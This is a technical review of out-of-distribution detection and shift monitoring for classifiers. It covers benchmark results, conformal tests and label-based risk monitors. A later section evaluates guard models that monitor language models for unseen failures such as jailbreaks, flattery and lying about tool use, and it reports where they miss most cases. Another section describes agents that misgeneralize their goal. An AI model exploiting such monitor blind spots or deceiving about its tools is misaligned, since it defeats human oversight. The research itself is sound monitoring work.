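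### Comparing distance from the hull with distance from a boundary

Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, bases a score on two distances in feature space, one to the convex hull of each class and one to the nearest decision boundary. The distance to a boundary sets a lower limit on confidence. If i is the predicted class, its boundary with class k lies at a distance of:

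[z(i) − z(k)] / ‖w(i) − w(k)‖

Suppose the nearest boundary is at least δ away, and let ρ be the smallest difference in length ‖w(i) − w(k)‖ between any two classes' weights. Every log-odds for class i is then at least δρ, so:

confidence ≥ exp(δρ) / [exp(δρ) + K − 1]

For a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, ρ was 0.876, so the network assigns at least 90% confidence to any input more than 5.07 from a boundary. The training hull was 10.4 across, and Yousefzadeh bounded the feature space by a cube 110 across. This leaves room for many points far from both the hull and the boundaries, and the network must assign them high confidence. Yousefzadeh calls this high confidence improper.

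The outward input shows why that can be a mistake. It is 7 units from the decision boundary and about 1.6 units outside the hull of class A, and the classifier's confidence is correct. Flagging inputs that are closer to a boundary than to the hull works better than setting a limit on the hull distance alone. This rule never flags an input that moves further out along x₁, because its distance from the hull stays about 5.5 units less than its distance from the boundary. An input that moves sideways stays 3 units from the boundary while its distance from the hull grows, so the rule flags it once x₂ passes about 5.5.

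The choice of features also affects the hull test. Before measuring distances, Yousefzadeh compresses the features with a method that keeps every direction that affects a logit and can drop those that affect none. If only x₁ remained in the running example, the sideways input would be at 3, well inside the hull of class A, and the outward input would be at 7, outside it. The test would then reject the clearest input and accept the one that is unusual in a direction the classifier ignores.

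The hulls still contain information about class. Assigning each CIFAR-10 test image to the class with the nearest hull gave 94.40% accuracy, compared with 94.37% for the network's own output. Computing each hull distance took about a tenth of a second on a graphics processor for a transformer with 1,000 compressed features.

### What benchmark results depend on

Benchmarks usually rank detectors by AUROC on collections of OOD data, and the ranking depends on where those data fall. If an OOD source scatters its inputs with unit variance around one of the three test inputs, the AUROCs follow from the Gaussian formulas.

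| Centre of the OOD source | Energy | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Outward (7,0) | 0.002 | 0.991 |
| Sideways (3,4) | 0.500 | 0.991 |
| Midpoint (0,0) | 0.967 | 0.896 |

Energy is the better detector for the source at the midpoint and no better than chance for the sideways one. Its 0.002 on the outward source would count as a complete failure in a benchmark, although it is that low because these inputs are clearer than the training data. Mahalanobis distance would score almost perfectly for rejecting them.

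*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) scores an input by how sharply a function of its features curves. Its supporting theorem assumes that OOD features shift towards regions of low confidence, which rules out the outward case. In the running example, the curvature for the usual training loss is 36p(1 − p), where p is the probability of A, so it is 9 at the midpoint and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ at the outward input. The paper's OOD collections, however, produced larger curvatures than ordinary data, which fits the earlier evidence that unfamiliar objects tend to lack familiar features.

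Yang and colleagues compared CORE with 16 other detectors on five networks, using eight OOD collections for each network. The table gives the average AUROC for some of the detectors. ResNet-18 and WideResNet were trained on CIFAR-100, and the other three networks on ImageNet.

| Detector | ResNet-18 | WideResNet | ResNet-50 | ViT | Swin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.782 | 0.744 | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 | 0.792 |
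| Energy | 0.803 | 0.772 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.806 |
| Energy after ReAct clipping | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.862 | 0.818 | 0.867 | 0.822 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 | 0.727 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.663 | 0.775 | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised length | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 | 0.836 |
| CORE | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.849 |

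CORE has the best average, but it leads normalised Mahalanobis distance by only 0.013. On the two CIFAR-100 networks, combining Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance scored higher than either alone, at 0.877 and 0.851. The very poor nearest-neighbour result on ViT is partly due to the ImageNet detectors using only 1% of the training images. With all the images, the nearest-neighbour score rose from 0.448 to 0.778. Clipping helped most on ResNet-50 and slightly hurt WideResNet, so a method that does well on one network may not do well on another.

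Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, suggest that the choice of detector matters less with better features. They took networks that other groups had pretrained on large general datasets, left them unchanged, and fitted two detectors to unlabelled examples of each task. One is Mahalanobis distance to a single overall mean. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small generative model on the features to estimate the gradient and curvature of their log-density, then divides the squared length of the gradient by the size of the curvature. For a standard Gaussian this ratio is ‖x‖²/d, which is close to 1 in the typical set.

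The comparison covered 59 network-task pairs, 51 for images and 8 for text. The table shows AUROCs for three sizes of DINOv3, an image network trained without labels. SSB-hard and NINCO contain objects that resemble ImageNet's classes but don't belong to them.

| Task and detector | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, ReSCOPED | 0.864 | 0.919 | 0.969 |
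| ImageNet subset against SSB-hard, Mahalanobis | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet subset against SSB-hard, ReSCOPED | 0.617 | 0.829 | 0.855 |
| ImageNet subset against NINCO, Mahalanobis | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |
| ImageNet subset against NINCO, ReSCOPED | 0.612 | 0.838 | 0.910 |

The pattern for text was similar but less regular. On requests to a virtual assistant, the largest Qwen3 language model scored 0.903 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.900 with ReSCOPED, while the older BERT scored 0.791 and 0.815. In separating film reviews from other kinds of text, BERT scored 0.965 with Mahalanobis distance, higher than any Qwen3 model, the largest of which reached 0.951.

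Two detectors can give similar results on these collections but score a clear case differently. In the running example, Mahalanobis distance to a single overall mean ranks the inputs as the leverage rule did, with the midpoint the most familiar and the outward input much more familiar than the sideways one. Distance to the nearest class mean scores the outward and sideways inputs equally. Barkley and colleagues measured how well the detectors separate collections, so their results don't show how either detector scores inputs clearer than the training data.

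### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot repair detectors that rely on an ordinary classifier. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training rewards a classifier for telling its own classes apart, so it need not learn the features that set other objects apart.
2. A score based on features measures distance from the training features, and a new object can have the same features as a known class.
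3. A score based on logits measures doubt about which listed label is correct, which differs from doubt about whether the input came from the training source.
4. So neither kind of score reliably detects a change of source.

Their example is a cat–dog classifier that receives an image of an airplane. If the airplane contains a feature that the network uses to tell cats from dogs, the network may confidently classify it as one or the other. Suppose the network detects long snouts and responds to the airplane's nose in the same way. The airplane's features then lie among those of dogs, and no calculation on those features can distinguish it from a dog.

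To test the premise about features, Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. They also trained an "oracle" on features from four ImageNet networks. The oracle is a linear classifier that sees examples of both ordinary and OOD features. Even it could not fully separate the harder OOD collections from the ordinary data, and they call its remaining error irreducible for any method based on features.

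The oracle's error is evidence of overlap in real networks, but it isn't a strict limit, because the oracle is linear. In the running example, a source centred on the midpoint and the training data are both symmetric about the origin, so every linear score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Mahalanobis distance, which isn't linear, reaches 0.896.

In the oracle experiments, restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required OOD examples, and directions chosen for one collection made detection worse on others. This is the decomposition problem again, because a developer who doesn't know what the OOD inputs will be can identify the directions that the classifier uses but not those in which a new object will differ.

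Li and colleagues examined the premise about logits using ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes. Networks were understandably unsure about these photographs, and logit-based scores separated them from truly new objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, an average of more than 60% of OOD images across 14 networks passed a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images.

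Li and colleagues then consider the usual remedies:

- Adding a feature-based score to a logit-based one helps on some collections and not on others, because both fail where the features overlap.
- Training the network to be unsure about a set of outliers lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known objects.
- Ensembles and similar methods measure doubt about the network's parameters, which shrinks as ordinary training data accumulate, even though new kinds of object remain possible.
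- An extra class for "anything else" works when the new objects resemble the examples used to train it. A network that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.
- Larger networks help slowly. The oracle still had an error above 5% on the features of a very large network trained on internet-scale data.

The conclusion is best read as a claim that these scores are not guaranteed to work. The airplane example shows that confident errors are possible, and the experiments show that they are common on some collections. Neither shows that the scores always fail, and many of the AUROCs above are far better than chance. The premise about training also applies less to networks such as DINOv3, which were not trained only to separate the classes in question. Barkley and colleagues' 0.970 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is consistent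 with this, and Li and colleagues themselves recommend broad pre-training for such detectors.

Li and colleagues propose that detectors should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This would correctly identify inputs from a new source, but a user couldn't rely on it to decide whether to trust the classifier. If class A inputs from the training source and inputs from a new source centred on (7,0) are equally common, the log-odds for the new source are 4x₁ − 20. An ideal detector therefore flags every input with x₁ above 5, and these are the clearest cases of class A. Li and colleagues accept that detecting a shift conflicts with answering correctly despite it, and they ask developers to choose between the two goals.

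### Whether OOD features are linearly separable

Cha and Lee (2025), in *Emergent Linear Separability of Unseen Data Points in High-dimensional Last-Layer Feature Space*, report a result that seems to contradict the overlap that Li and colleagues found. They fitted a linear classifier to features from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and it separated the CIFAR images from images of house numbers almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.9996 to 0.9998. On small artificial data sets, the separation became clearer as they increased the number of features from 16 to 256.

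The convex hulls of two finite sets of points are disjoint if and only if a flat surface can completely separate the sets. Complete separation requires an AUROC of exactly 1. With an AUROC of 0.9996, the fitted surface puts some pairs in the wrong order, so the result doesn't establish that the hulls are disjoint.

Even complete separation may mean little, because a flat surface can separate almost any two groups of points if there are enough dimensions. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that for N points in general position in d dimensions, with labels assigned at random, the chance that a flat surface separates the two labels equals the chance of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 512 features, the chance of separation is 100% for up to 513 points, 50% for 1,026, and less than one in a million for 1,200.

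Cover's result undermines any claim of separability that rests on a few hundred examples. But it can't explain near-perfect separation between whole collections, because CIFAR-10's test set alone has 10,000 images. So the photographs and house numbers must differ systematically in feature space.

That difference could still be slight in each feature. If two sources have 512 independent features with equal variance and their means differ by only 0.21 standard deviations in each one, the best linear score has an AUROC of 0.9996. A new camera might cause a shift of that size even if the objects stayed the same. The classifier may ignore the direction that separates the sources, as with the sideways input, or rely on it, as with the outward input. Even when the sources are separable, the user still has to find out how they differ.

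A detector that judges one input at a time has no second collection to fit, and in high dimensions ordinary new inputs also lie outside the training hull. Cha and Lee therefore score an input by the margin of a support vector machine, the classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible gap. When one group is a single input, the margin is half of Courrieu's distance from that input to the convex hull of the other group.

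To save time, Cha and Lee use the hull of only 300 training points from the predicted class. A second version divides the margin by the largest logit, so the score again depends on the classifier's own direction. In the running example, the outward and sideways inputs both have a margin of about 0.8 from class A. After division, the outward input is the most familiar of the three, with a score of 0.04. The sideways input scores 0.09, and the midpoint's score is infinite because its largest logit is zero.

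On ImageNet, dividing by the logit raised the AUROC for OOD objects similar to the training classes with all three networks, from 0.751 to 0.783, from 0.770 to 0.785 and from 0.725 to 0.737. For less similar OOD images, it raised the AUROC with two networks and lowered it with the third, from 0.929 to 0.915. These figures are well below the 0.9996 for house numbers, but that result came from different image collections and from a linear classifier that was trained on examples of the OOD data, which the margin did not use.

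## Telling harmful shift from harmless shift

Developers who monitor a deployed classifier usually see new inputs in batches, and they need to know whether the error rate is about to rise. They can't determine this just by detecting that the source of the inputs has changed.

Suppose classes A and B are equally common, with centres at 2 and −2 and a variance of 1 each, and the classifier predicts A for any positive value x. Its log-odds for A are 4x, which is correct for the training source, and it misclassifies 2.3% of inputs. The error rate falls to 0.13% if the centres move outward to 3 and −3, and rises to 15.9% if they move inward to 1 and −1.

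A common measure of the size of a shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With y for the class, it is an average over samples from the new source:

KL = average of log [p_new(x, y) / p_old(x, y)]

Moving a Gaussian of unit variance by one unit gives a divergence of 0.5, so the outward and inward shifts are the same size, although the outward shift divides the errors by 17 and the inward shift multiplies them by seven. Without labels, a developer can measure only the divergence of the inputs, which is about 0.50 for the outward shift and 0.42 for the inward one, so the harmless shift looks larger than the harmful one.

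### Testing whether anything has changed

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs could have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the share of each sample that falls below a given value and takes the largest gap across all values. In the worked case this gap is about 0.19 for both shifts. With 1,000 inputs from each source, a gap of 0.06 is significant at the 5% level, so the test would detect both shifts almost every time and give them nearly the same score.

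The usual way to apply such tests to images comes from *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018). The method reduces each image to a few numbers, tests each number separately, and requires stronger evidence the more numbers it tests. On simulated shifts of MNIST and CIFAR-10, testing the classifier's softmax probabilities worked best. With 100 new images, testing these probabilities detected 47% of the shifts, compared with 36% for raw pixels. With 10,000 images, the figures were 79% and 72%.

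Some of the detected shifts did no harm. In one experiment, the training images showed objects from angles between 0° and 175°, and the new images showed the same objects from the other side. The test detected a clear shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not drop. Even MNIST's standard training and test sets showed a detectable shift, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

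The group typicality test from Nalisnick and colleagues compares a batch's average of −log p(x) with the training average. It responds more strongly to the harmless outward shift than to the harmful inward one. In the worked case, using the true training density, the difference is about 0.56 for the outward shift and 0.13 for the inward one. The average for a batch of 25 inputs from the training source typically varies by about 0.12, so the test would flag most outward batches and miss most inward ones. Inputs that move inward enter the low-density gap between the classes, but they also leave the sparse outer tails, and the two effects largely cancel.

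Conformal p-values turn any OOD score into a test with a known false-alarm rate. The developer computes the score for n held-out inputs and compares the new input with them. *ConfHit* (2026) gives the standard formula, which for a score that rises with unfamiliarity is:

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If three of 199 held-out inputs score at least as high as a new input, p is 4/200, or 0.02. When the new input comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among them. The p-value is then 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, regardless of what the score measures or how the data are distributed.

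This guarantee is an average over possible held-out sets, so an unlucky set can produce more false alarms. The p-values of different inputs also depend on one another, because they share held-out data. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that this dependence is positive, which lets developers control the expected share of false alarms among the inputs they flag. The paper also gives a version whose guarantee holds for the held-out set in use.

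The table shows the results of two conformal tests on the worked case, each set to flag 5% of ordinary inputs. One scores an input by its distance from the nearest class centre, and the other by how low the classifier's confidence is.

| Measure | Training source | Outward shift | Inward shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 2.3% | 0.13% | 15.9% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
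| Group typicality | 0 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Inputs flagged by distance | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Inputs flagged by low confidence | 5% | 0.5% | 21% |

Both conformal tests have exactly their nominal false-alarm rate, yet they rank the shifts in opposite orders. Held-out data determine how often a test raises an alarm when nothing has changed, but whether an alarm indicates a harmful shift depends on the score.

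### Estimating accuracy without labels

The confidence score did well in the worked case, but it is less reliable for estimating the error rate under shift. A classifier that is 90% confident on average should be wrong about 10% of the time. This method works on the training source, where it gives 2.3%. For the outward shift it gives 0.27%, which is twice the true rate but still tiny. For the inward shift it gives 8.3%, which misses more than half of the increase in the error rate over the training source.

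The estimate is too low because the relationship between the feature and the class has changed. At x = 0.5 the classifier gives A a probability of 88%, which was right for the training source. After the inward shift the true probability is 73%.

Importance weighting doesn't solve this. It measures the error on labelled data from the training source, giving more weight to inputs that have become more common. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume that the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Even with perfect weights, importance weighting would estimate an error of 8.3% for the inward shift, the same as the average confidence does, because both apply the old relation between features and labels to the new inputs.

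The error can be far larger. Suppose the new source contains only objects from neither class, and their feature values happen to follow the outward distribution. Both methods would again estimate an error rate of 0.27%, but every answer would be wrong. No calculation on the feature values could correct the estimate, because they have the same distribution as in the harmless case.

Real classifiers also tend to become overconfident under shift. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that confidence-based estimates of accuracy get worse under natural shifts, and that confidence can become unreliable even where accuracy partly holds up. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) studied classifiers that withhold predictions when uncertainty is high. These classifiers fell further behind an ideal one, which withholds exactly the predictions that would be wrong, as shifts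 grew stronger.

In the inward shift, confidence still ranks the inputs correctly and is lowest for those nearest zero, so declining to classify those would help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large networks for satellite images under corruptions such as cloud and motion blur, and found that this ranking can fail. On clean images, refusing to classify the 10% with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest. This gain shrank to zero as the corruption became more severe. For the most overconfident networks it became negative, meaning that their predictions were correct more often on the refused images than on the ones they kept.

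### Tests aimed at harm

Some recent methods try to detect only the shifts that lower accuracy. They rely on the fact that a model can often be made to contradict its own answers more easily on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor that uses such disagreement and needs no training data once it is running. Under certain assumptions, the monitor is guaranteed to raise few false alarms for harmless shifts and to detect harmful ones reliably, though its detection rates varied noticeably between runs.

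Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, adapted the idea to prior-fitted networks. These are models for tables of data that read a labelled training set as part of their input and classify new rows without further training. Their monitor, CALD, works as follows:

1. It sets aside some labelled rows from the training source, called anchors.
2. For each new batch, it briefly retrains the network's last layers to classify the anchors correctly while contradicting the network's original answers on the batch.
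3. If the batch resembles the training data, the two goals conflict and the error on the anchors stays high. If the network can achieve both, the error on the anchors is lower.
4. CALD raises an alarm if that error is lower than in all but 5% of trials with familiar batches.

Given this design, CALD should probably raise no alarm after the outward shift, because changing the classifier's answers on very clear cases of A would also make it misclassify ordinary ones, which keeps the error on the anchors high.

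Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD with two networks, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 datasets, and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. The table gives the share of batches on which a monitor was right, meaning that it raised an alarm for a harmful shift or no alarm for a harmless one. Adult contains census records, Bank contains marketing calls, Camelyon17 contains tissue images, and Waterbirds contains images of birds against misleading backgrounds.

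| Monitor | Adult, accuracy up 9.4 points | Bank, down 4.4 | Camelyon17, down 8.9 | Waterbirds, down 11.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0% | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0% | 5% | 43% | 18% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0% | 0% | 95% | 97% |
| Kernel two-sample test | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 100% | 2% | 19% | 46% |
| CALD with TabICL | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99% |

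On Adult, the network became more accurate, but 12 of the 15 existing monitors raised an alarm on almost every batch. Their high scores on the harmful shifts therefore mean little, since a monitor that always raises an alarm would also score 100% there. CALD raised no alarm on Adult. It raised one on almost every Bank batch, but accuracy there had fallen by 4.4 points, close to the limit of 4.8, so this is hard to call a mistake. CALD failed more clearly on a dataset of diabetes patients, where it raised an alarm at least 92% of the time even though accuracy rose by 2.3 points.

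The paper explains why no monitor based on features can avoid such errors completely. The change in accuracy depends only on how much probability the shift moves into or out of the region where the model is wrong, but the monitor responds to movement anywhere. In a simulation with two features, CALD mostly raised no alarm for a shift of 0.7 standard deviations along the decision boundary, but it raised alarms at 2.1. Movement along the boundary, like the sideways input's, has no effect on accuracy.

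CALD's false-alarm rate should be at most about 7% with the 50 calibration rounds used. That guarantee doesn't cover the results in the table, because Nguyen and colleagues used known shifted data to choose a setting for each dataset. They report similar average detection with a fixed setting. The method's stated scope also excludes new classes, deliberate attacks and changes in how features relate to labels, which are cases where confidence is most likely to be undeserved.

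Another approach is to tolerate small shifts. *USAD* (2026), which presents a method for detecting deliberately altered images, proposes testing whether two distributions are close enough rather than equal. Its example of a harmless shift is CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches, its two statistics detected more than 99.5% of altered batches. But the same change of test set counts as harmful in Nguyen and colleagues' study, where accuracy fell by 12.4 points. Whether a shift is harmless depends on the model as well as the data, and a tolerance based only on the size of the shift would accept both shifts in the worked case or reject both.

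### Checking a few labels

Labels can show whether a shift is harmful when features cannot, and a developer may not need many. In the worked case, the classifier would make about two errors on 100 labelled inputs if nothing had changed, and about 16 after the inward shift. An alarm triggered at seven errors would go off falsely less than 1% of the time and would detect the inward shift more than 99% of the time. It would almost never go off after the outward shift.

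Rabanser and colleagues suggested labelling the inputs that look most typical of the new source. They trained a second classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones, then checked the original classifier on the inputs that the second scored as most likely to be new. In the worked case, these would be the most extreme inputs after the outward shift, almost all of which are classified correctly, and the inputs nearest zero after the inward shift, about half of which are misclassified. The check would correctly identify the outward shift as harmless and the inward shift as harmful, but it would greatly overestimate the overall error rate after the inward shift.

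Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many that another model supplies. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is:

error by model labels on unlabelled inputs + (true error − error by model labels) on labelled inputs

Suppose the model labels imply an 8% error rate on 10,000 unlabelled inputs. On 200 labelled inputs they imply 8.5%, but the true rate there is 16%. The corrected estimate is 8 + (16 − 8.5), or 15.5%. The correction removes the bias on average no matter how poor the model labels are, and if they are good, the estimate is more precise than one based on the 200 labelled inputs alone.

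The monitor raises an alarm only when a lower bound on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit set by the developer, even if monitoring continues indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues point out that monitors without any labels have such guarantees only if the model's confidence is reliable in some specified way, which is hard to check.

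### Detectors that respond to appearance

Some developers want to detect new classes and ignore changes in appearance. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) shows that common detectors tend to flag changes in appearance and miss new classes. Its dataset contains 31,807 images from 637 classes that are not among ImageNet's usual 1,000 but look much like them. Its creators spent 20 hours removing ambiguous classes by hand.

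They compared these images with pictures of the usual classes in an unusual style, such as sketches. A detector of new classes should rate the new objects as more unfamiliar than the sketches. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 networks. In the last column, a detector has to separate correct answers from both wrong answers and new objects.

| Detector | New objects against sketches | New objects against ordinary images | Detecting errors |
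|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.464 | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Energy | 0.399 | 0.799 | 0.831 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.307 | 0.648 | 0.659 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.263 | 0.593 | 0.550 |

Every figure in the first column is below 0.5, so the detectors usually rated a sketch of a known object as less familiar than a photograph of a new one. Confidence was the least affected. It was also the best of the nine detectors at finding errors, and no other detector beat it by as much as 0.01 at separating new objects from ordinary images.

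For example, the classifier recognised an ostrich in a photograph with almost 100% confidence, and three newer detectors rated the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the new objects. After the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the classifier was still 98% confident, but two of the detectors rated the image as more familiar than only about 61% of the new objects.

The researchers also ran the detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar data, so every AUROC should be near 0.5. But the detectors rated blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Part of the detectors' response to appearance therefore comes from the structure of the network and the score rather than from training.

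### Language models and safety monitors

It is hard to say what lies outside a language model's training data, because these models learn from enormous collections of text. The classifiers that monitor them for unsafe behaviour, called guard models, have usually been trained on many known kinds of failure, so a researcher who wants to test a guard model on something new has to find a kind that was not in its training data.

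Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own guard models on 85,164 conversations that excluded certain failures. They tested the guards on seven kinds of excluded failure, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), extreme flattery and lies about the use of software tools. The underlying language models' original training data may have included text about such failures, so the failures are new only relative to the safety training.

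They added OOD scores to the guard's score. One was perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a language model trained on safe conversations. Another was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's internal features from those of safe conversations. They gave each OOD score the largest weight that did not increase the number of familiar unsafe conversations missed, and set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations would exceed it. To measure false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar text, they translated safe conversations into Swahili.

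| Monitor, based on Gemma 2 9B | New failures caught, average | Jailbreaks caught | Safe Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 61.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 64.7% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both | 45.7% | 70.0% | 97.8% |
| Guard and a model's stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 52.5% | 1.1% |

The OOD scores helped about as much as a large increase in model size. In another family of models, the best combination of a guard and OOD scores with 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat a guard alone with 32 billion. But even with both scores, the monitor caught less than 3% of the conversations in which a model lied about its tools or wrote insecure code.

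A Swahili conversation resembles the sideways input. It is far from the training data in a way that has nothing to do with safety, and the guard on its own classified all of these conversations correctly. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis distance cut the false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6% without reducing the share of failures caught. This fix needs few examples once developers know which harmless change to expect.

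The study did not test unusually clear cases, but its design suggests how the combined monitor would treat them. In one guard's features, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. A conversation beyond the unsafe end would raise both the guard's score and its distance from the safe data, so the monitor should flag it. A conversation beyond the safe end would lower the guard's score and raise the distance only slightly. Distances in the study were typically between 50 and 100, and moving four standard deviations further out would raise a distance of 70 only to √(70² + 4²), or 70.1. The monitor would therefore probably accept an unusually clear safe conversation.

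*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, a guardrail that learns only from safe prompts, about 40,000 of them, and treats anything sufficiently different as a possible threat. Three language models convert each prompt into feature vectors, which T3 rescales to length 1. T3 then describes the prompt by its neighbours, for instance by how many safe prompts have it among their nearest neighbours. It compares this description with those of safe prompts, using either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe examples.

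The table shows the share of safe prompts that each system flags when its threshold catches 95% of the harmful ones. The last column gives the lowest rate among the other safety systems in the comparison.

| Benchmark | T3, support vector machine | T3, Gaussian mixture | Best other safety system |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive posts | 2.0% | 2.5% | 51.7% |
| Davidson, hate speech | 3.5% | 3.7% | 10.7% |
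| AdvBench, harmful requests | 17.3% | 15.8% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench, jailbreaks | 45.4% | 53.6% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 58.5% | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| OR-Bench, safe prompts that look risky | 25.2% | 22.2% | 14.8% |

The results for offensive posts are impressive but may partly reflect differences in style. The safe prompts are instructions to an assistant, while OffensEval and Davidson contain social media posts, so a detector could separate the two without detecting offence, much as image detectors respond to sketches. OR-Bench is a harder test of whether T3 can identify safe prompts, and Llama Guard, which was trained on labelled unsafe examples, raised fewer false alarms on it than T3.

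T3 has no direction from safe to unsafe, so it can't measure how clearly safe a prompt is. If an unusually clear safe prompt differed from the safe examples only in the length of its feature vector, rescaling would remove the difference and T3 would accept it. If the vector pointed in a new direction, with few safe neighbours, T3 would probably flag the prompt. T3 would also flag a clearly unsafe prompt only for being unusual, so it could accept one that closely resembled the safe examples in wording and topic.

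### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

An agent chooses actions instead of labels, and after a shift it can competently pursue the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin is always by the right-hand wall, so an agent that runs to the wall earns the same reward as one that looks for the coin. When the coin is somewhere else, an agent trained this way may run past it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

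Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such agents ask a supervisor for help and compared ways of deciding when to ask. Help consistently improved performance. But when the decision was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all.

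If a level with the coin in a new place has almost the same features as a training level, no score computed from those features can flag it. The agent's confidence is then undeserved even though the input looks familiar, as with an unlisted object at the centre of class A. In later work, some of the same researchers found that having the agent ask for help after a long time on a level without solving it worked better than sophisticated OOD detectors. This simple rule works because it uses the agent's lack of success, which is evidence from outside its features.

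### What a report of shift should contain

To decide whether to keep using a classifier, a developer needs to know how large the shift is and whether it moves inputs toward or away from the decision boundary. The average of all the inputs may not show the direction. In the worked case, it stays at zero because the two classes move in opposite directions. The average log-odds for the predicted class do show the direction, and so does the share of low-confidence inputs when compared with its normal level on held-out data.

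The table gives such a report for the two shifts and for the new objects that have the same features as the outward inputs. For ordinary data, the average log-odds are 8.1 and the low-confidence share is 5%.

| Entry | Outward shift | Inward shift | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Average log-odds for the predicted class | 12.0 | 4.7 | 12.0 |
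| Inputs with low confidence | 0.5% | 21% | 0.5% |
| Expected errors among 100 labelled inputs | 0.1 | 16 | 100 |

Only the labels distinguish the first column from the last. The developer should label a random sample of all the new data, including the inputs on which the classifier is most confident, because checking only doubtful inputs would miss the errors in the last column. If the developer can label more inputs, they can choose the ones that look least like the training data, as long as they report the error rate on those inputs separately.
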